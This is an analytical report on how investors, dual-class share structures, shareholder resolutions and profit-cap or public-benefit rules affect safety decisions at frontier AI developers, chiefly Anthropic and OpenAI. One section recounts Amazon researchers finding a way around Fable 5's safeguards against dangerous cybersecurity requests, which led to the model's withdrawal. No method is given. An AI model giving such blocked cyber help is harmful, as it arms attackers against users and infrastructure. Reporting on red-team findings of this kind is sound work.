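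Cloud companies also earn fees by selling Anthropic's models to their customers. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

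Suppliers need their customers to keep growing, which gives them a reason to want faster releases, though they may not always do so. Anthropic relies largely on revenue from customers who can leave with little or no notice to pay its computing bills (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The suppliers' shareholders are watching too, since by May OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies had yet to fulfil, according to The Decoder.

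But a supplier with a ten-year contract should also care whether its customer survives that long. In the cloud example, the $100 billion left on the contract pushes the investor slightly towards caution. The effect is weak for a company like Amazon, whose shares in Anthropic are worth more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. It is stronger for suppliers such as Broadcom, which are mostly creditors. A lender gets back only its money and interest if the developer wins the race, but can lose the whole loan if the developer collapses.

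### What rights the investors have

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain confidential information from all five companies.

They found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. To varying degrees, the contracts also gave the cloud companies rights to be consulted, some control over certain decisions, and exclusivity. The cloud companies could also get sensitive technical and business information that was unavailable to others.

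This is much better than a venture investor's standard information rights. A cloud company that hosts and resells a model may learn of a safety problem before most of the developer's own shareholders do. But a right to be consulted is not a veto, and the FTC's staff, who were studying competition rather than safety, do not appear to have found any contract that let an investor postpone the release of a dangerous model.

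OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, using an early version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model and later confirmed it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers. Under British law, a deal can count if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. Such influence can come from votes, board seats or commercial dependence.

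- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction. Anthropic's British revenue was below £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply enough of any relevant market. This left open how much influence Amazon had.
- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA decided that Google had not acquired material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but that this had not grown into control. It therefore could not review the partnership as a new merger, and it warned that this was not a clean bill of health.

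Microsoft had no ordinary voting shares in OpenAI at the time. Its influence came largely from OpenAI's need for its money and computing, and the CMA noted that OpenAI had begun to rely on it less for computing. So an investor without votes can still have influence if the developer can't easily replace it. Anthropic has been careful to avoid such dependence, and buys computing from all three of the largest cloud companies.

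The decisions about Anthropic also came before nearly all of the contracts in the table, and the CMA might reach a different conclusion about Google today. But material influence over a company's commercial policy does not necessarily include influence over when it releases a model.

### How Amazon's warning took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 was the general-use version of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, including Amazon. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release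 several times and the government did not object.

Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way to get cybersecurity help from it that its safeguards were supposed to block. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding on a call that White House officials had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and described the problem with Fable 5, but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

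On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade the company, but Anthropic's side said that the first warning came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

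Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Amazon stayed out of the negotiations. In late June the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the models had been offline for about two and a half weeks.

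### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such attacks. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if every flaw of this kind led to a recall.

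Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told the Washington Examiner that the government had misread the report, that it discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code, and that defenders need models with these abilities (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so it may have expected her to be sympathetic. But according to Roytburg, dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that can write secure code.

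According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), officials thought the flaw gave access to dangerous capabilities. An administration official argued that similar flaws in weaker models were less reassuring because Mythos was in a class of its own. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the flaw. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion.

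The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, and the government has not published any that would settle the question. But the government may have been worried about more than this flaw. The National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls before the launch, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite, and officials were unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared Mythos. The administration had also been fighting with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this played any part. If officials already wanted to act, Jassy's call may mainly have given them an opportunity, and a similar call about a developer on better terms with the White House might not have led to any action.

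### Why did Amazon report it?

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask large cloud providers for security advice, and that the company does not share details of those discussions. Nolan notes a claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though it is unclear whether the tests were a response to that request.

Roytburg's article gives the less charitable explanation. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, said Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases", because Amazon sells rival models through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. Dion Hinchcliffe, another analyst, thought Amazon was falling behind in building leading models and so would not suffer much if the leading developer had a setback.

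The three-part result gives some reason to doubt this. Shortly before the episode, Fortune estimated that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic, worth $135 billion to $160 billion. If losing its best models cost Anthropic 4% of its value, Amazon's stake would lose $5 billion to $6 billion. For Amazon to gain overall, its competing businesses would need to capture more than about 15% of what Anthropic lost. Amazon's own models are not that popular, and even the full $50 billion would buy only a small part of OpenAI. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, which makes it less likely that a large shareholder would sabotage it.

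A subtler commercial motive is that a company selling many developers' models gets better terms from each if none is far ahead. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors in October that he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using several. Amazon would presumably prefer that future to one in which everybody needs Claude, but a ban lasting a few weeks seems unlikely to bring that about.

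Amazon also has an unusually strong selfish reason to worry about cyberattacks. AWS runs computers for a large part of the economy, so attackers who got help from an AI model might well use it against Amazon or its customers. Most Anthropic shareholders would bear little of that harm. In the formula, the harm to Amazon is a loss in ΔR, which pushes it towards caution even if it is neither altruistic nor treacherous.

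Jassy may also have expected much less to happen. It is unclear whether he thought the conversation would lead to export controls, though he must have known that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. If he expected officials to ask for a quick fix, the call would have seemed to carry little risk. It seems most likely that he was sincerely concerned and not very reluctant to see a competitor embarrassed, but no public evidence rules out the other explanations.

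### A warning that went through the government

This is the clearest known case of a large investor in a frontier developer raising a safety concern that led to a model's withdrawal. It counts against the claim that investor pressure is weak. A critic could say that one phone call from a shareholder achieved more in a day than the official testers had in months.

But Amazon used none of its powers as a shareholder. It held non-voting shares and notes, and nobody seems to have reported that it asked Anthropic's board for a withdrawal, threatened to sell its stake or held back money. It did not need information rights either, because its researchers found the flaw by testing a model already on sale. The other companies that called officials could take the same route whether or not they owned shares.

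A tester without legal powers needs investors to press a company to act on the dangers the tester finds. In this case, an investor, Amazon, found the danger, and officials forced Anthropic to act. Anthropic kept the model online after Amazon privately told it about the danger, until the government intervened. This is only weak evidence that private pressure would have failed, because Anthropic had at most three days to respond and Amazon may never have asked it to withdraw anything.

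Other strategic investors could try the same thing, since Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also have skilled researchers and access to senior officials. Whether they would want to depends on how their stakes compare with their other businesses. They now know that a call about one flaw can take a whole product off the market, which might make an investor with a large stake more hesitant to call next time and one with a strong competing product less hesitant.

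## Who holds the votes, and what shareholder resolutions have achieved

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on ordinary matters, so it could not have voted against Fable 5. Most shareholders in frontier developers are in a similar position, because either their shares carry no votes or someone else holds more votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Two are ordinary investments, and the other three exist only to give somebody a vote.

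| Class | Who holds it | Financial value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the other directors |
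| E | Staff other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The founders' 50.1% of the votes makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce that percentage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

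The founders' control has two limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, he notes, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

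Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve all this. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Its later article, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, reported that the company was asking shareholders to agree. Investors with billions of dollars at stake evidently agreed to give up what influence their votes had, a few months after the government forced two of the company's models offline.

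### What 5% of the votes buys

A pension fund that bought 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote (5% of 49.9%). It would have no vote on the directors the trust elects, who make up a majority of the board. It could vote on the remaining directors, but the founders decide those elections.

This 2.5% would be expensive. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a charitable fund. Lichtenberg puts these at about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. If Amazon's and Google's stakes are all Class N, at most about 11 billion shares are Class A. Five per cent of 11 billion shares would have cost around $55 billion at the first day's closing price.

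The public has less than the full 49.9%, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. By the same rough arithmetic, those shares make up 15% of the class and give the founders another 7% of the general vote. If the founders vote all their shares the same way, they have about 57%, and all other shareholders have about 43%.

The fund is most likely to matter when the founders disagree. If they deadlock, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes, and the fund's 2.5% effectively becomes 5%.

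Amazon and Google cannot gain votes by converting their Class N shares. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its shares because of safety concerns, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. A founder with 240 million shares worth $97 each has about $23 billion, and would lose over $900 million from a delay that reduced the company's value by 4%. After giving away 80%, the same founder would lose less than $200 million from that delay, and would keep the same control over the Class F share. This should make caution easier, although founders may also care about how much money their charities get.

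### Votes at the other developers

**OpenAI** is still private, so less is known about its share classes. When it reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had about 26% of the for-profit company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. OpenAI has since sold new shares to Amazon, Nvidia and others, which diluted both stakes, probably to between 20% and 25%. The size of a stake matters little for control, since the Foundation appoints every director and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

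At **SpaceX**, Elon Musk holds shares that carry extra votes. Before the company went public, he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, according to a filing with the US telecoms regulator.

**Alphabet** has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the votes with somewhat more than a tenth of the shares.

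**Meta** also gives its founder's shares ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Benzinga.

**Microsoft and Amazon** have one vote per share. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns about 8% of Amazon, and no individual owns nearly as much of Microsoft. These are the two companies where outside shareholders could win a vote, but in AI they are better known as suppliers and investors than as developers of the most capable models.

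Investors readily buy shares with weak votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Shares in technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the gap does not show that founder control improves returns. But an investor who insisted on equal votes would have missed some very good investments.

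### What the AI resolutions asked for

Shareholders of a listed American company can put a resolution on the ballot at its annual meeting. Nearly all resolutions are advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes.

The table lists some of the main votes on AI at the four large listed companies. The last column estimates support excluding the founders' votes, assuming the founders voted against.

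| Company and meeting | Request | Support | Without founders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | Just under 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% | About half |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% | 40–45% |
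| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the data used to train AI | 36% | 36% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | About 26% | About 26% |

The Meta figure shows how much difference the founder's votes make. Zuckerberg has about 60% of all the votes, but some other shareholders don't vote, so his share of the votes cast is closer to two-thirds. If the 17% in favour came entirely from the other third, about half of the votes cast by other shareholders supported the resolution.

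Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, filed the three misinformation resolutions. Each asked for an annual report on the risks that AI-generated falsehoods posed to the company's business and to public welfare, what the company planned to do about them, and how well that was working. Including public welfare meant asking managers to look at harm that would not reduce their own company's profits.

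The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, filed the Amazon resolution, requesting a committee of independent directors to oversee the risks of developing and deploying AI. This request got the least support of the six and is the most relevant to a government test result, since such a committee would be an obvious place to send one.

The most popular request came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, which asked Microsoft about the risks of using other people's data improperly. The group's similar resolutions at other technology companies in 2025 also failed. Copyright holders were already suing AI developers when Microsoft's shareholders voted, so the potential cost was fairly clear. An investor who cares only about money would be more interested in that cost than in harm to strangers.

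The six resolutions asked for reports and committees. None sought to delay a model, and no resolution at these companies in 2024 or 2025 seems to have done so. A shareholder who supported Arjuna's resolution might well have opposed postponing Gemini by a week.

It is also hard to show that the votes changed anything. Microsoft published its first transparency report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after Arjuna's resolution received a fifth of the votes. But the company had already promised the White House such a report in July 2023.

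Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet give much more support to equal voting rights. Resolutions for one vote per share regularly get about a quarter of all votes at Meta and about 30% at Alphabet. Those totals are a large majority of the votes not held by the founders, who vote the resolutions down each year.

### Why a resolution cannot stop a launch

Even a shareholder who wanted to put a delay to a vote might have to wait more than a year. A company's deadline for resolutions is normally 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement, the document that sets out the business of the annual meeting. Alphabet usually sends its proxy statement in April and meets in June, so its deadline falls in December. If government testers reported in March 2027 that a Gemini model was dangerous, shareholders could first vote on a resolution about it in June 2028, when the model would probably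 be obsolete.

The resolution would also probably never reach the ballot. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out resolutions that concern its "ordinary business", including those that try to micromanage it, and the timing of a product launch is a clear example of ordinary business. A resolution could instead ask for a general policy, such as a promise not to release any model within 60 days of an adverse government finding. This would solve the timing problem because the policy would already be in force when the next finding came, but companies would presumably still call it micromanagement.

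American rules became less favourable to shareholders in 2025. Until then, the SEC's staff had often protected resolutions on issues of broad importance to society. In January 2024, for example, they refused to let Apple exclude a union request for a report on its use of AI. The changes since then include:

- **A narrower test.** In February 2025, SEC staff said they would look at whether an issue was significant to the particular company, and not just to society. Microsoft could hardly deny that AI is significant to it, but a company could argue that a specific risk, such as biological weapons, is not.
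- **Less supervision.** In November 2025, the staff stopped giving their own view on most requests to exclude resolutions, for meetings in the season up to September 2026. A company that said it had a reasonable basis for excluding one could expect no objection. Shareholders who disagreed had to sue.
- **A doubt about all advisory resolutions.** The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in October 2025 that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to put advisory resolutions to a vote. If a court agreed, Delaware companies could exclude every one of them.
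- **Texas.** A 2025 law lets listed companies based there accept resolutions only from holders with $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes, who must also canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes. If SpaceX adopted these rules, anyone filing a resolution would have to canvass Elon Musk.

People who bought Anthropic shares at the listing cannot file a shareholder resolution before November 2027. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, an investor must have held $25,000 of shares for at least a year, or a smaller amount for longer.

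A company can also exclude a resolution that won too little support in earlier votes. To come back, a resolution needs 5% support after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three. These percentages count all votes cast, including the founders'. At Anthropic, if everyone voted and the founders opposed a resolution, it would need nearly 60% of the other votes to come back after its third attempt, so the company could exclude a resolution that a clear majority of those votes had supported.

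### How the large funds vote

No founder has enough votes to block a resolution at Microsoft, so the result depends on big institutions. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which mostly run index funds, together hold about a fifth of the shares. If all three vote against a resolution, it needs about 63% of the remaining votes to pass.

BlackRock and Vanguard vote against most environmental and social resolutions. BlackRock supported about 4% of them in the year to June 2024, and fewer than 2% the year after. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in 2024. Both say that many of these resolutions are too prescriptive or ask for things that companies already do. They may be right about any particular resolution, but Vanguard's record suggests it is unlikely to put much pressure on companies.

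Index fund investors own shares across the whole market, so they have reason to worry about the harm an AI developer causes outside the company. But a fund company earns only a tiny fee on each dollar it manages, and it would pay the full cost of studying a model's safety.

The SEC has also made it riskier for large investors to press companies. An investor with more than 5% of a company can use a short disclosure form if it is passive. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor might lose this right by pressing managers to change a policy, for instance by making its vote for a director depend on the change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say. A fund manager that threatened to withhold its vote from Microsoft's chairman unless the company delayed a model would be close to the SEC staff's example.

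Some other institutions take more interest in AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General have published expectations for how companies should manage it, and both supported the request for a report from Apple in 2024. Their expectations call for boards that understand AI, proper risk management and transparency, but don't address when to release a model.

Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, introduced a policy on AI for 2025. Under the policy, it may recommend voting against directors if there is evidence that poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. That gives directors some reason to be careful beforehand. But neither a government warning about an unreleased model nor a disaster that harmed only non-shareholders would trigger the policy.

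### Letters against Anthropic's listing

The closest thing to a public investor campaign over frontier AI safety came in autumn 2026, and it concerned a share sale rather than a model.

In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to pause its listing. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* says he wanted it to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first. Levine oversees the city's pension funds, which held $330 billion at the end of August and provide benefits to more than 750,000 people, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). He warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could badly hurt the share price.

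Levine, New York City's comptroller, represented a large pension investor when he asked Anthropic to delay its IPO on safety grounds, and he based his argument on shareholders' own losses. But 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, citing a CNBC interview, reported that the city's existing interest in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, or about 0.003% of the pension money, and was held through private funds. Levine therefore risked very little by annoying the company, but he also had very little leverage beyond refusing to buy shares.

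Anthropic did respond to Levine's letter. Citing a post on X, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that the company had opened a line of communication with Levine by 16 October. The day before, Anthropic had announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Amodei had promised such access in September, so the announcement is not good evidence that the letter had an effect.

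On 2 November, after the prospectus had revealed the founders' voting control, Levine repeated his warning and added a complaint about weak shareholder rights, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The other campaigner was SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions. In September it asked Anthropic to delay the listing over safety concerns, as reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It then wrote to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which were selling the shares, to ask for a postponement. On 10 November, SOC published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

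Writing to the banks was sensible, because a company cannot easily list without them and they worry about being sued over a bad prospectus. They also stood to earn large fees. SOC had done something similar with SpaceX, asking the SEC to examine the company's disclosures and warning that its governance made managers hard to hold to account. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* notes that SOC owned no SpaceX shares.

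On the day of SOC's letter to investors, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with another $26 billion coming from companies in the AI chip business (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*). Eight days later, it priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so if Levine's and SOC's letters put off any buyers, others more than replaced them.

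Refusing to buy shares works only if demand is weak enough for the company to notice. It is also an odd test of concern about safety, because postponing Anthropic's listing would not have delayed any model. The company could have continued training models while private.

### Investors who bought in for safety

Some wealthy people invested in AI developers mainly because they were afraid of AI. They did so early, when a few million dollars could still buy some influence.

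The best-known investor concerned about AI risk is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He reasoned that a developer will get money from somebody, so it is better for the money to come from a person who worries about the risks and can raise concerns from inside.

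Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that the strategy had largely failed. He was ambivalent about Anthropic, since a new company that cares about safety is also one more company in the race. That spring he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer paused, including Anthropic, whose first big funding round he had led.

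Early investors can lose their influence quickly, as happened at DeepMind. Tallinn stopped being a shareholder when Google bought the company. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, gave up in 2021. A former investor had little hope of winning a change that the founders could not get from inside the company.

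In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, promised OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million over three years, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The money was a grant rather than an investment, but the foundation openly said that it wanted influence over safety and governance. One of its staff, Luke Muehlhauser, also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Board members can ask to see a test report and argue for delaying a release, which is far more than a holder of Class A shares can do. Neither company publishes its board's discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether these directors ever delayed a model.

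Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency companies put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. He said he cared about AI safety, but Anthropic gave him shares without votes, which turned out to be wise. After his conviction for fraud, the administrators of the bankrupt business sold the stake, and the largest buyer was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. The administrators had a duty to get the best price for the people he had defrauded, whether or not the buyer shared his views on AI.

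The best argument for these investors is that they helped shape the companies before large amounts of money arrived. Anthropic's early shareholders accepted a trust that would eventually choose most of the directors, and more ordinary venture funds might have refused. But the much more ordinary shareholders of 2026 also accepted founder control, which suggests that investors will agree to almost any terms when a company is growing this fast.

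### Do founders block caution or protect it?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that founder control could protect long-term research from shareholders who want faster returns, but that it also leaves safety decisions to a very small group. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (The Next Web) reports that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires this kind of control.

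Founder control matters only when the founders and the other shareholders disagree. It blocks caution when the founders want to release a model that the others want to delay, and protects caution when the positions are reversed. Its overall effect on caution depends on which disagreement is more common.

The vote at Meta is the best evidence that founders block caution. About half of the other shareholders' votes supported a report on AI misinformation, but Zuckerberg's shares reduced support to 17% of the total. The resolution might have passed if every share carried one vote, though it would only have produced a report. Founder control looks less important in comparison with Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling founder and where the AI resolutions in the table received between 10% and 36% support. One possible reason for the higher support among other shareholders at Meta and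 Alphabet is that a fund can vote for a resolution there without any risk of its passing.

There is also some evidence for the protective reading. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and told investors that it could lose customers over the dispute. Shareholders with full voting rights might have objected, though this happened before Anthropic's listing, and there seem to be no reports that its private investors tried to stop it. A company without controlling founders also risks a takeover. If a cautious developer's shares fell far enough, a less cautious company could buy it and release the model.

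Shareholders can also put pressure on a founder they cannot outvote. In October 2022, Meta's investors were unhappy about its spending on virtual reality, and one of them, Altimeter Capital, published a letter asking for cuts. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day after poor results. Zuckerberg could not be outvoted, but within two weeks he announced 11,000 job cuts, and he called the following year the "year of efficiency". If a safety delay caused a fall of that size, a founder who controlled the votes might still give in to shareholders.

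On the evidence so far, founder control has not blocked much pressure for caution, because other shareholders have applied so little. It has probably not done much to protect caution either, since no shareholder seems to have used a vote to demand an earlier release. Its main effect is to make safety depend on who the founders are, which might be good if they would accept a large loss to avoid a disaster and bad if they think the danger is exaggerated.

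Founders can also change their minds, as Anthropic's did when they dropped the pledge to stop. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would still use it after a missed revenue target. If the founders split evenly over whether to pause and the decision somehow came to a shareholder vote, the Class F share would follow the vote of the Class A holders, who would have just seen the company miss its target.

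## What capped-profit and public-benefit rules require, and who can enforce them

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted legal rules that limit how much investors' interests determine company decisions. These rules let a board delay a model after a safety warning, even if investors want it released. There is much less evidence that the rules change what investors want.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, which were far too small to pay for the computing it needed. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Everything above the cap went to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and its share of the profits came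 to $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

The cap was partly meant to share OpenAI's profits, which might be enormous if it built an AI that could do most human work. Most of them would go to a charity with a duty to humanity. OpenAI also hoped that limiting returns would give investors and staff less reason to pursue profit at the expense of safety. Its operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

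### When a cap makes an investor careful

Suppose an investor with a $10 million stake in a company can choose between a careful strategy and a rushed one. Rushing has a 10% chance of destroying the company and a 90% chance of making the stake worth 25% more than it would be under the careful strategy. These figures are illustrative.

| Payout from care | Expected payout from rushing, without a cap | Expected payout from rushing, with a $1 billion cap | What the capped investor prefers |
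| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $225 million | $225 million | Rushing |
| $850 million | $956 million | $900 million | Rushing |
| $1,000 million | $1,125 million | $900 million | Care |

Without a cap, the investor should always rush. The cap gives the investor a reason to prefer care only if care would pay more than $900 million, or 90 times the original investment. If rushing had only a 1% chance of destroying the company, that threshold would rise to 99 times, even closer to the cap.

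The cap also gives the nonprofit a financial incentive to rush. In the last row of the table, the nonprofit gets nothing if the developer takes care, because the investor's payout exactly reaches the cap, but it has a 90% chance of getting $250 million if the developer rushes. The arrangement therefore depended on the nonprofit's directors caring about something other than money.

If an investor bought into OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion, and later share sales halved their percentage, they would reach the cap of 100 times their money, on paper, once the company was worth $200 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, so the cap was starting to matter for the earliest investors shortly before OpenAI removed it. It would have had little effect on people who bought in at $300 billion. Even with a cap of ten times their money, the company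 would have had to reach $3 trillion before the cap gave them any reason to be more careful.

### Why investors wanted it gone

Venture investors expect most of their investments to do badly and a few to do extremely well. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of returning 20 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average, it doubles the investor's money. If returns are capped at ten times the money, it only breaks even on average, so an investor seeking a profit would have no reason to take the risk.

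A profit cap low enough to make investors careful also deters them from investing, and OpenAI needed more and more of their money. In 2023 it reportedly agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. By 2024, new investors were making their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure.

Sam Altman gave a different reason in a letter to staff in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many good ones. This is a fair argument about profit sharing, because competing companies are less likely to make enormous profits. It is less convincing on safety, because competition makes investors want to hurry.

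### What the attorneys general asked for

OpenAI couldn't simply abolish the cap, because profits above it were due to a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts that OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved the change. Investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake of about 26% in place of the excess profits, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

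The attorneys general also obtained several promises about safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
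- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, these are the strongest safety powers at any frontier developer. If government testers reported that an OpenAI model was dangerous, the committee could stop the launch without asking investors. Directors who must ignore shareholders' returns also cannot use the 4% threshold from the worked example, where a three-month delay cost shareholders $60 billion. They could still decide to release the model, because the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that people would benefit from having it sooner.

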